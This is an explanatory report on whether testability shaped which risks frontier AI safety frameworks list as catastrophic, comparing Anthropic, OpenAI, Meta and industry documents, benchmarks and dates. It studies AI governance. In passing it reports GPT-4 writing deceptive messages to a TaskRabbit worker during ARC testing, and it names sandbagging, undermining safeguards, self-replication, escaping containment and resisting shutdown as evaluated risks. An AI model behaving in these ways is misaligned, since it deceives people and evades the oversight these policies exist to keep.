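# Did measurability decide which AI risks count as catastrophic?

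## The claim, the frameworks and how the claim can be tested

A frontier AI framework is a published policy in which a company that builds highly capable AI models names the severe risks it will test those models for and commits to stronger safeguards if the tests find danger. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. At an AI summit in Seoul that same month, sixteen companies promised to write such policies. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, the research organisation that introduced the concept.

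Lawmakers now build on these policies, which began as voluntary documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how California and the European Union do this. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million when they break their own rules. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice that requires a framework. A risk on a company's list therefore gets tests, staff and some legal weight, all of which it may lack if the company leaves it off.

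Most of the lists focus on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself or acts beyond human control. They rarely include slow, society-wide harms, such as people losing control of the economy and the state as AI takes over their work. One explanation, which this report calls the measurability explanation, is that developers listed risks because they could tie them to capability thresholds and benchmarks. For example, a company can test whether a model helps someone grow a pathogen, but it has no test for the erosion of a democracy.

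### From threat model to safeguard

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) divides a typical framework into risk identification, risk assessment, risk mitigation and governance.

The company starts with a threat model, a plausible route from an AI model to a catastrophe. For example, a person with some scientific training might want to build a biological weapon, lack the practical knowledge, and get it from the model. Next the company sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which its ordinary safeguards no longer suffice. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy set one threshold at a model's ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. OpenAI's version requires the help to be meaningful compared with the tools available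 in 2021. This comparison is essential because people can also get help from other sources, such as a library. Researchers use the word "uplift" for how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with whatever else they could use.

The company then runs capability evaluations, which test what the model can do, or help a person do, under set conditions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran uplift trials with novices, tested how far the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, a public benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule). If the results put the model at the threshold, the company must add safeguards, typically tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to run a copy) and restrictions on what the deployed model will help with.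 Nine of the twelve policies also contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight contain conditions for halting development.

Under OpenAI's rules, a model designated "Critical" for cybersecurity needs safeguards during development as well as at release. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had met this threshold, making it the first OpenAI model to receive that designation. OpenAI judged that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Such safeguards use extra compute. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% and reported that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

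Developers' lists are very similar on weapons and cyberattack but differ much more on other risks. Of the twelve policies that METR compared in December 2025, eleven covered biological or chemical weapons, six covered AI that automates AI research, and two covered manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar core set of risks, to which a minority of developers add others, such as unlawful discrimination at scale. According to the report, several developers added manipulation or misalignment (a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend) during 2025.

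"Catastrophic" has a rough numerical meaning in this literature. Alaga and colleagues use at least 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in economic costs, and concede that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Anthropic's 2023 policy used thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but counted only devastation that an AI model caused directly and that would not have happened without it. That condition matters a good deal for the risks that the lists omit.

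### Structural risk and gradual disempowerment

Zwetsloot and Dafoe introduced the idea of structural risk in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). Analysts at the time sorted AI risks into misuse, where somebody uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended. Both labels direct attention to the last step before the harm, and to a single person or machine that could have acted differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe asked about cases where changing any one actor's behaviour would barely reduce the danger. Their example is the European railway network before the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, and so helped to bring on a war that many of them entered defensively. This was neither misuse nor an accident, because the trains ran as designed and nobody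 used them improperly. Historians still dispute this interpretation, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge, but the mechanism is clear even if the railways are a poor example of it.

Their example for AI concerns nuclear deterrence. Suppose better data processing lets one state track another's missile submarines. The second state can no longer count on being able to retaliate after an attack, so it has a reason to strike early in a crisis. A war that began this way might involve no AI weapons.

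A structural risk arises from how AI changes incentives and institutions, and needs neither a malicious user nor a malfunctioning model. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered this as a perspective to set beside the other two, and the same event can fit more than one of them. They discuss the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018, which first looked like a plain failure of machine vision. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an over-sensitive system would make the car look bad next to competitors' vehicles. The crash was therefore an accident with a structural cause. Some of the listed dangers also have structural causes, so the question of whether structural risks are on the list cannot be answered perfectly cleanly.

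Gradual disempowerment is the structural risk most relevant to the measurability explanation, because its proponents claim the highest possible severity for it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with the familiar story of an abrupt AI takeover. People influence the economy, culture and the state partly through explicit means, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour and thought. The paper argues that as AI replaces that labour, both kinds of influence weaken, and losses in one system make losses in the others worse.

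A state that depends on taxing its citizens' wages has a lasting reason to keep those citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content. If firms move one job after another to AI systems because the systems are cheaper, wages shrink and the treasury comes to depend on a few companies that own the systems. The government then starts to resemble a rentier state, which lives off oil or a similar resource and can neglect a population whose work it does not need. If AI also runs the administration, the government no longer relies on the cooperation of clerks and inspectors either. Elections may continue. Every step is legal and probably profitable, and no single model release makes a safe situation dangerous.

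The scenario is an argument about where incentives lead, and nobody has observed its end state. Nobody has observed an AI-assisted pandemic either, so the lack of a precedent cannot by itself explain why the lists include the pandemic but not this scenario.

### What "measurable" can mean

People who say that a risk is or is not measurable may have quite different things in mind.

They may mean that somebody can test a model's relevant ability before release, for example with biology questions, hacking exercises or uplift trials. The EU Code of Practice uses "measurable" in this sense when it requires companies to define measurable tiers of risk in terms of model capabilities.

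They may mean that somebody knows how ability translates into harm. A score on a biology benchmark is little help in estimating the chance of an epidemic unless one also knows how many people would try to cause one, at which step they would fail without the model, and whether the model helps at that step. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes this difficulty in social science terms. It treats Anthropic's policy as a measurement model, a rule for inferring something nobody can observe from things that people can. Courts do this when they use criminal history to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Anthropic's policy infers catastrophic risk from indicators that include test scores and the results of red-teaming (experts trying to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model). The inference lacks validity if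 the indicators do not track the risk, and lacks reliability if different evaluators would classify the same model differently.

Or they may mean that people can observe the harm once it begins. A successful attack on a power grid is observable. A fall in the share of national income that goes to wages is also at least partly observable, and researchers have started to propose similar indicators of disempowerment.

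A risk can be measurable in one of these senses but not in the others. For biological weapons, a model's relevant abilities can be tested fairly well, but the link from ability to harm is much less certain because there is no record of AI-enabled attacks from which to estimate it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, acknowledges this trade-off. Its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes capability thresholds as more measurable than thresholds set on risk itself, but as a less direct measure of the risk that ultimately matters. For gradual disempowerment, nearly the reverse is true. Some of the harm would show up in economic statistics, but no accepted pre-release test indicates how much a given model contributes to it.

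An ability can be more or less testable. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (2025) finds that nearly all developers agree CBRN threats belong at the top of the scale, but that specific, verifiable metrics for these threats are lacking. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and report that thresholds often use words like "severe" or "acceptable" without tying them to a measurable condition. If "measurable" means having a settled test with an agreed cut-off, it is doubtful that the listed risks qualify. Measurability could explain why these risks were listed only if the word means something looser, such as that somebody can write a test for the risk.

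### Three strengths of the claim

The strongest version of the measurability explanation is that developers listed every risk they could test and no others. No author appears to defend this version in print. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), the nearest thing to an official industry account, contradicts it. It gives four features that make a risk suitable for a framework, and measurability is not one of them. The four are that AI adds to the danger beyond what existing tools allow, the harm would be severe and large in scale, there is a credible path to it, and it could come suddenly or be irreversible.

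A more modest claim is that developers first judge some risks severe, on whatever grounds, and then keep only those for which they have or expect tests. One source for this claim is OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which lists "measurable" among five criteria that a capability must meet before the company tracks it. This is one company's stated rule and does not establish how the other eleven developers chose.

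The weakest version claims only that, once developers have chosen the risks, measurability affects how they define each category, where they set its thresholds and which categories get the most attention. The EU Code's requirement for measurable tiers is an example, since it applies to risks that a company has already identified. The Forum's remark about biosafety thresholds is another. Hardly anyone would dispute this version, but it matters in practice because a category that developers define by what tests can measure may no longer match the danger that led them to list it.

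Critics of the frameworks sometimes come close to the measurability explanation without asserting it. Kasirzadeh objects that Anthropic's original definition of catastrophe left out harm that AI causes indirectly and the combined harm from many models that are each below the threshold. She presents this as a flaw in the definition but does not attribute it to a preference for measurable risks. Stelling and colleagues found that the frameworks concentrate on predefined categories and that most companies score near zero on commitments to look for risks they have not already identified. These findings suggest that developers inherited their lists of risks to some extent, but they do not show where the lists came from.

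On a rival reading, developers took their categories from elsewhere and later used measurability as a respectable justification. Cybersecurity and national security are the obvious candidates. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers adapted threat modelling from these fields, and that governments generally acknowledge the listed risks, in some cases through established international law. A company that consulted people from those fields in 2023 would have listed weapons and cyberattacks even if no benchmarks existed. The dates are consistent with this reading. OpenAI wrote in its beta framework of December 2023 that it "will be building" evaluations for its tracked categories, and published its measurability criterion sixteen months later. The choice of risks may also depend on a document's audience. In 2025 OpenAI moved persuasion out of the Preparedness Framework, yet a separate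 document it wrote for regulatory obligations covers harmful manipulation.

Both sides can also accept that listed risks might tend to be measurable even if no developer had considered measurement. A sudden attack with an identifiable perpetrator is easy to recognise as a catastrophe and easy to break down into tasks that a model can attempt in a test. A correlation between being listed and being measurable is therefore weak evidence that measurability decided which risks were listed.

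### What the claim predicts

Four predictions follow from the measurability explanation, and they are not equally good at separating it from its rivals.

If measurability guided the choice, the people who drew up the lists should cite it among their reasons. This is easy to check, but such citations would be weak evidence, because developers could also cite measurability to justify a choice they had made for other reasons. Stronger evidence would be a developer explaining its selection at length without mentioning measurement, which would be hard to reconcile with the filter version of the claim and even harder with the whole-list version.

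If the claim is right, tests should also exist before the categories that depend on them. The rival reading predicts the opposite order, or no particular order, so dates can help distinguish the two readings when stated reasons cannot. The filter version could still explain a category that came before its test, because a company might list a risk that it expects to be able to test for soon. But that explanation needs evidence that the company expected this at the time, since otherwise it would fit any sequence of events.

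The sharpest prediction is that, among risks experts consider similarly severe, developers listed only the measurable ones. A severe risk that they listed without any usable test counts against both the whole-list version and the filter version. A severe risk that they could measure but left out counts only against the whole-list version, because measurability may be one of several filters, as it is at OpenAI. Neither exception counts against the claim that measurability merely shapes the categories.

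Holding severity constant is difficult because developers state severity in deaths and dollars, and a loss of political influence is hard to convert into either. A risk can therefore look less severe because it is hard to count, in which case measurability has already affected the selection before anyone compares the risks. A fair comparison has to use severity judgements from people who were not working with those units.

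Finally, if measurability decided which risks were listed, the tests for those risks should have construct validity, meaning that they measure what people say they measure. For example, a model that passes a biological-weapons evaluation should give a would-be attacker little help, and a model that fails should give a lot. Poor tests would be a bigger problem for the frameworks than for this explanation, because a developer may have chosen a risk in the sincere but mistaken belief that its tests were good. But if developers knew from the start that the tests were poor and listed the risk anyway, measurability can hardly have decided their choice.

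## Reasons the frameworks give for choosing their categories

The clearest written support for the measurability explanation is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of that policy. OpenAI reserves its strictest treatment for Tracked Categories, which are the capabilities it measures at each release the policy covers and prepares safeguards for in advance. A capability qualifies only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

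- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal pathway, enabled by frontier AI, to a severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can "construct or adopt capability evaluations" for abilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
- Severe: a plausible threat model in the area leads to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
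- Net new: without frontier AI, nobody can bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of perpetrator.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome occurs, people feel the harm immediately, or the harm is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

A risk can count as "measurable" before OpenAI has a test for it, as long as OpenAI is able to construct or adopt one. The abilities that the test measures must also closely track the potential for harm, though the definition doesn't specify how closely. A virology quiz would fail this criterion if models that scored well on it couldn't help make a virus. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, approves the threat models.

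A risk must meet all five criteria to be listed, so readers cannot tell from its absence alone which criteria it failed. Gradual disempowerment fails on measurability because it has no accepted test, but it may also fail on severity because a loss of influence over the state is hard to express in casualties or dollars. Dropping the measurability criterion might therefore not be enough to put it on the list.

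OpenAI also leaves itself room for judgement. It describes its selection as a holistic assessment that draws on its own research, outside experts, the Frontier Model Forum, the US government and legal mandates. After this assessment, it "may decide" to monitor a capability.

### What OpenAI took from Meta and what it added

In a footnote, OpenAI credits Meta's February 2025 framework with partly informing its criteria. Meta (2025) had four criteria: a risk must be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI adopted the last two almost word for word. Meta defined "catastrophic" as having large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects, while OpenAI used numbers to define "severe". OpenAI also added a criterion called "measurable", which was not among Meta's four.

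Meta's definition of plausibility included something close to a measurability test. Meta had to identify a causal pathway and define at least one "simulatable" threat scenario along it, which it said would ensure an "implementable, evidence-led approach". OpenAI's definition of "plausible" lacks the scenario requirement. OpenAI seems to have moved this practical part of Meta's criterion into a separate criterion, although the footnote does not include that detail.

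Simulating a scenario is less demanding than measuring a risk. In one of Meta's scenarios, an AI system breaks into a fully patched corporate network from start to finish. Testers can build such a network and see whether a model can break into it. Meta tests an essential part of the pathway rather than simulating the whole catastrophe, because a barrier remains if the model cannot get an attacker through that part. It is much less clear how anyone would do the same for a labour market or an electorate.

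Meta acknowledged that it could run these scenarios better than it could measure their results. It wrote that the science of evaluation was not robust enough to give definitive quantitative metrics for uplift, so experts would assess uplift and senior managers would approve the result. In February 2025, then, Meta was willing to list risks that it could test only by judgement. Before applying any criteria, it had also limited the framework to outcomes that could arise as a direct result of developing or releasing a model, a condition that few structural risks would meet.

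### Risks held back until someone can test them

OpenAI keeps a second list, called Research Categories, for capabilities that do not meet the five criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. Some are there because they need more research and threat modelling before anyone can rigorously measure them. Others do no direct harm but could weaken OpenAI's safeguards against the tracked risks. In April 2025 the list had five entries: long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons.

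Research Categories have much lighter consequences than Tracked Categories. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold in a Tracked Category, OpenAI's policy is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. For a Research Category, OpenAI promises to work on threat models and tests and to share summaries where feasible. Some Research Categories also bring extra checks, mostly for models that have already crossed a threshold in a Tracked Category. OpenAI may make a Research Category a Tracked Category once the research matures.

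This rule is good evidence for the filter version of the measurability explanation. In it, OpenAI says that a potentially severe risk can get weaker treatment because nobody can rigorously test for it yet. The rule does less to explain why gradual disempowerment is on neither list. If the lack of a test were the only obstacle, gradual disempowerment would naturally belong in the Research Categories. A more likely obstacle is that both lists cover things a model can do, whereas gradual disempowerment depends on what firms and governments do with many models. OpenAI touches on this when it explains why it dropped persuasion, saying it believes many of the challenges there need solutions "at a systemic or societal level".

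Meta adopted a similar rule a year later in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the 2025 document in April 2026. The new framework keeps the four criteria, but its introduction describes further outcomes that Meta considers potentially catastrophic. Meta says these need more research before they can be rigorously measured and "designated as a catastrophic outcome for the purposes ...". The wording is close to OpenAI's, and Meta may well have borrowed it, as OpenAI had borrowed from Meta. In this one document, measurability does decide what counts as catastrophic, at least officially.

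The rule splits loss of control, a category Meta added in the same version. Meta tests for people losing the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment or to monitor it in operation. It says it focuses on these failures because it has "more mature, measurable threat models" for them. It sets aside two others, an AI system escaping containment and people losing the capacity to oversee AI at all.

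Of the risks named in these policies, Meta's scenario of lost human oversight comes closest to gradual disempowerment. Organisations build AI deeply into their operations, its output exceeds what people can supervise, and people's skills decline because they depend on AI to do the supervising. Meta adds that this can happen gradually as reliance on AI grows throughout society, until effective human intervention becomes infeasible. Meta leaves the scenario out because existing evaluation approaches are "too nascent", so a slow and partly structural risk is excluded for lack of a test. The scenario is narrower than gradual disempowerment, though, because it concerns whether human operators can understand and override AI decisions, and barely covers citizens' influence over the economy or the state.

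Measurability also affected how Meta defined the part of the category it kept. Meta's criteria require a causal pathway to a catastrophic outcome. For loss of control, however, Meta looks for failures of specific control mechanisms and assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow. It does not try to list the catastrophes, many of which it considers unforeseeable. The control failures give testers something definite to look for, but their link to the harm is vaguer than the one Meta requires for weapons or cyberattacks.

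Meta applies a looser standard of measurement to the benefits of AI than to its risks. It admits that many benefits, such as faster scientific research, are hard to quantify and that some subjective judgement is unavoidable, but it still insists on weighing them in decisions about development and deployment. Meta does not explain why unmeasurable benefits can count in favour of releasing a model while unmeasurable risks are left out of the framework until better tests exist.

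### Speed, severity and the cost of a long list

The Frontier Model Forum's four features do not include measurability. The Forum gives a practical argument for one of them, speed or irreversibility. Sudden harms typically give little warning, so developers may have no time to react once one begins and need to take precautions beforehand. If a harm builds up over years, people can in principle watch it and respond as it develops, so a test before release is less useful. On this argument, developers could leave gradual disempowerment out of their frameworks even if a perfect test for it existed.

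The Forum, OpenAI and Meta all join speed and irreversibility with "or". Read literally, their criteria cover a slow harm if nobody can reverse it, so gradual disempowerment would qualify if people could not win back the influence they had lost. Its slowness would exclude it only if developers read "or" as something closer to "and". Meta seems to do this. Directly below the criteria in its 2026 framework, Meta notes that some catastrophic harms may fall outside the framework because, for example, they "unfold gradually", and that it addresses them through other safety processes. This reason for excluding slow harms is independent of Meta's remarks about tests.

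Severity is harder to separate from measurement, because the Forum describes it in countable terms, as severe harm to many people or tens of billions of dollars in economic damage. The Forum cites the UK's National Risk Register, which classifies an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage. It also quotes a broader and less countable definition that developers could have used, from the US emergency agency FEMA, which includes disruption severely affecting national morale or government functions. A serious loss of democratic control might meet FEMA's definition without killing anyone, although FEMA was presumably thinking of disasters.

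The Forum comes closest to a measurability argument when it discusses agreement between countries. It says that governments generally acknowledge the listed risks, while cultural factors may affect how people perceive other AI risks. It then argues that this universality makes the listed risks well suited to safety engineering methods, such as technical assessments and defined thresholds. In this argument, the fit with the methods is a result of the agreement, not the reason for listing a risk. The Forum also includes autonomous behaviour among its areas of consensus while noting that this risk lacks established assessment frameworks, which suggests that a risk did not need a usable test to be included.

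OpenAI gave different reasons again for the categories in its first framework, the beta of December 2023, which tracked cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. Specialised versions of a model may be more dangerous in one domain than in another, so OpenAI wanted to test each domain separately and respond when the risk in any one of them rose. Separate categories would let it use domain experts to build tailored tests, and aim safeguards at one domain with less disruption elsewhere. OpenAI also wanted a fairly compact set of categories for operational efficiency.

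These reasons explain only how OpenAI divided up the risks it had already chosen. The beta explains the choice itself in one sentence, which describes the categories as the minimal set of "tripwires" needed for any catastrophic scenario that OpenAI could reasonably envision. The idea is that OpenAI does not have to list every catastrophe if each one depends on at least one of a few abilities. For example, a model must be able to act autonomously before it can escape human control, so testing for autonomy gives a warning whatever the model would do afterwards.

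The tripwire argument is about coverage, so it would justify a short list even if measurement were easy. It is less convincing for structural risks. A model capable enough to replace most office workers would probably also set off the autonomy tripwire at some point. But the beta's response is to secure the model and reduce its risk score before release, and neither step would change employers' incentive to replace workers with it once it was on sale.

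### Anthropic's narrower tests

Anthropic turns to measurement after it has named a risk. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) has a threshold for AI that can automate or dramatically accelerate research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or rapidly disrupt the global balance of power. Anthropic gives energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself as examples, but for now its evaluations cover only AI research.

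Anthropic says that AI research probably suits the current strengths of AI systems and is "more tractable to assess" than other domains. It adds that faster AI research could by itself quickly bring on all the other threats in the policy. That would justify starting with AI research even if every domain were equally easy to test, so tractability cannot fully explain the decision. Even so, Anthropic is starting with the part of the risk that it finds easier to test, and the parts it leaves for later include some of the more structural ones. For example, a country that suddenly gained a large lead in energy or robotics could upset the balance of power without any model being misused or malfunctioning.

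"More tractable" is also only a relative claim. Anthropic revised its definition of the automated-research threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". One difficulty was whether to count the threshold as crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down, so that overall progress stayed constant. Anthropic decided not to.

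Anthropic's policy gives no general criteria for choosing which risks to include, but Anthropic promises to explain its criteria in the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months. It describes the policy as focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. Its current definition of catastrophic risk covers existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and no longer includes the casualty figures or the requirement of direct causation that it used in 2023. Gradual disempowerment would easily fit this definition, but none of the policy's thresholds is set on it. An overly narrow definition of catastrophe may have explained this omission in 2023, but it cannot explain it now.

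### Legal duties and the revisions of 2026

Legal requirements give developers another reason to cover a risk, whatever their own criteria. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with California's transparency law and the EU Code of Practice. It covers harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as cyberattack and CBRN weapons. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Anthropic similarly deals with statutory definitions of catastrophic risk in separate documents. A company may therefore have two lists of risks, one based on its own criteria and one based on the law.

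OpenAI may change its criteria as it rewrites the framework, much of which dates to 2023. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (August 2026) reports changes concerning monitoring, earlier safeguards and research into how models reason, but none to the choice of categories. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post from 18 November 2026, similarly focuses on the protections the company uses during training, internal use and public release, including a policy of training frontier models without live internet access.

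The table lists the reasons by date. None of the documents relies on severity and speed alone, though the Forum's nearly does.

| Document | Is measurability a reason? | Other reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, beta framework, December 2023 | Not as a criterion; tailored tests are one benefit of separate categories | Minimal set of tripwires, operational efficiency |
| Meta, version 1.1, February 2025 | Not by name; a plausible risk needs a scenario that Meta can simulate | Severity, novelty, speed or irreversibility |
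| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Yes, as one of five criteria | Plausibility, severity, novelty, speed or irreversibility |
| Frontier Model Forum, June 2025 | No | Added risk, severity, credibility, speed or irreversibility |
| Meta, version 2, April 2026 | Not among the four criteria, but a reason for holding outcomes back | Same as in version 1.1 |
| OpenAI, governance framework, May 2026 | No | Legal requirements |
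| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Only for deciding which part of one category to test | No general criteria in the policy |

### What a stated reason can show

A published criterion is evidence of the rule a company professed when it published it. OpenAI already tracked weapons, cyberattack and autonomy in December 2023. The revision of April 2025 was the first since then, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), so the original list stood for sixteen months without the five criteria. The criteria therefore cannot show why OpenAI first chose those risks. They may explain the changes OpenAI made in April 2025, but even that is uncertain, because they appeared in the same document as the new list. OpenAI could have settled the list first and written criteria to match it.

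OpenAI's beta framework gives reasons for its categories but does not make measurability a condition. This counts against the filter version of the claim, but not very heavily, because OpenAI gave only one sentence to explaining why it picked these risks and not others. The beta's method is also to track risk through evaluations, so OpenAI may have assumed that a tracked risk needs a test and seen no need to say so.

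Developers also have a practical reason to care about measurability that has little to do with how they rank dangers. A framework is a set of if-then promises in which a test result obliges the company to do something expensive, so each promise needs a trigger that people can recognise. Meta gives a similar reason when it says its criteria are meant to produce a framework that is "implementable". On this view, a company can leave a risk out of this kind of policy because it is hard to measure, and still consider the risk grave. Meta calls the harms it excludes "serious", and Anthropic says it considers other risks important too. The frameworks cannot show whether those risks get comparable attention elsewhere in each company.

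A company's explanation of a choice is probably more revealing after the company has abandoned it, because it no longer has to defend the choice. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to replicate itself as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards. It said it had been trying "to establish some threshold" while it developed a better understanding of the threats. By this account, Anthropic wanted a threshold before it clearly understood the danger the threshold was supposed to detect.

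## Whether the tests or the categories came first

If developers chose which risks to list based on which tests existed, the tests should be older than the lists. The lists are older than the best-known public benchmarks for weapons and cyberattack, but testing for AI that acts on its own began before the lists.

### The lists of 2023 and the benchmarks that followed

In May 2023, before any company had a frontier AI framework, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) listed nine dangerous capabilities that developers should test for. Its twenty-one authors included staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which later published the first three frameworks. Shevlane and colleagues noted that very few existing evaluations deliberately targeted risks on an extreme scale.

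The first policy list came two months later, when several AI companies accepted the voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to test new models with particular attention to five areas:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks
- cyber capabilities
- the use of tools, including control of physical systems
- the capacity to self-replicate
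- societal risks such as bias and discrimination

The White House called safety evaluation "an open area of scientific inquiry" and had the companies promise to advance it, without claiming that good tests for these risks already existed. The same month, the think tank CNAS (2023) said there was no straightforward way to identify the full extent of such systems' dangerous capabilities.

Four more lists appeared by the end of the year. In September, Anthropic (2023) named two sources of catastrophic risk in its first Responsible Scaling Policy: misuse, with CBRN and cyber threats as the examples, and "autonomy and replication". In October, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Its definition of a "dual-use foundation model" gives three examples of serious risk: making CBRN weapons easier for non-experts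 to obtain, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

In November, governments meeting in Britain endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and the UK government reported that cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation caused particular concern. OpenAI published its beta framework, with its four tracked categories, in December.

Biology and cyberattack are on all five policy lists. The other entries (self-replication, evasion of human control, disinformation and persuasion) are each on only some of the lists.

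The best-known public benchmarks came after the White House list. WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, appeared eight months after it, in March 2024. Cybench, which uses tasks from hacking competitions, and RE-Bench, which covers AI research, followed later that year. The Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, appeared in 2025. The table also includes earlier tests, most of which their creators ran privately. METR was then called ARC Evals.

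| Date | Lists and policies | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| By May 2023 | Shevlane and colleagues list nine capabilities | ARC Evals tests GPT-4 and Claude for autonomy; OpenAI and outside testers try GPT-4 on cyber operations and on buying chemicals |
| July 2023 | White House commitments | |
| August 2023 | | ARC Evals publishes a report on its autonomy tests |
| September 2023 | Anthropic's first policy | Anthropic publishes five sample autonomy tasks and mentions earlier biology tests |
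| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | |
| December 2023 | OpenAI's beta framework | |
| March 2024 | | WMDP |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | |
| Later in 2024 | Anthropic adds a threshold for AI research | Cybench, RE-Bench |
| 2025 | | Virology Capabilities Test |

WMDP, Cybench and the Virology Capabilities Test came out after the 2023 lists, so they cannot be the reason those lists include weapons and cyberattack. The private tests are harder to rule out as a reason.

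### Private tests for autonomy and biology

ARC Evals tested GPT-4 and Claude for what Shevlane and colleagues call self-proliferation before the White House put self-replication on its list. The tests took place before the wider release of either model. A self-proliferating model could break out of its local environment, earn money, spend it on computing power and run many other AI systems. While evaluating GPT-4, ARC used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs.

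ARC Evals, which already had an autonomy test, also helped to write the first policy with an autonomy threshold. Anthropic credited it with originating the responsible scaling framework and thanked it particularly for its expertise in evaluating autonomy.

Anthropic's policy is much more precise about autonomy than about anything else. It describes five sample tasks, including building a simple worm that spreads to poorly secured machines. Each is meant to take a human expert two to eight hours. A model passes a task if it succeeds at least once in ten tries, and it reaches the threshold if it passes at least half of them.

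For weapons and cyberattack, Anthropic published only a plan for developing tests from threat models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* called the autonomy procedures "impressively detailed" and the misuse procedures "much less well-defined".

Autonomy therefore fits the measurability explanation best. But ARC Evals presumably built its test because it already considered self-replication dangerous. Shevlane and colleagues cite research on AI systems that resist shutdown from as early as 2016, long before anyone tested GPT-4. The test may have helped turn this concern into a policy, but it did not cause the concern. Anthropic also called the test's five tasks placeholders and said they would almost certainly change substantially.

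The order is less clear for biology. Before it published its policy, Anthropic had tested a model similar to Claude 2 for capabilities relevant to biological risk and found it below the level that would call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic described its next round of biology evaluations as a more systematic version of this work. So Anthropic was not necessarily guessing when it assumed that biological risk could be tested, even though there was no public benchmark in 2023. Explaining a company's list of risks depends on which tests the company knew about, and these may include tests that nobody outside it has seen.

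### Measured and expected to be measurable

A risk has been measured if somebody has run a test for it and can report how a model did. It is expected to be measurable if the people drawing up the list believe someone can build such a test. In September 2023 Anthropic had measurements for autonomy and some for biology. For cyberattack and the other weapons, it seems to have had little more than an expectation that tests could be built.

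Anthropic wrote that it had focused its evaluations on the dangers that it thought would probably come earliest and that it expected "to be able to design reasonable assessments" for. The filter version of the measurability explanation needs this kind of evidence, dating from when the choice was made. The statement predates OpenAI's measurability criterion by nineteen months.

There are two reasons not to make too much of this. First, Anthropic was explaining which risks it would evaluate. Second, it had already defined catastrophe as direct damage, which excluded gradual disempowerment before the question of tests came up. In a footnote it called broader societal processes "also important, but outside the scope of this document", and it did not give testability as the reason. Gradual disempowerment would probably also have failed the condition that a danger be likely to arise early.

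The other reason is that Anthropic did not expect very much of its tests. It called evaluations for weapons and cyber risks "fundamentally difficult" and acknowledged disagreement about every part of the work, from the threat models to the tests themselves. It listed those risks anyway, so it was not strictly excluding risks that were hard to measure.

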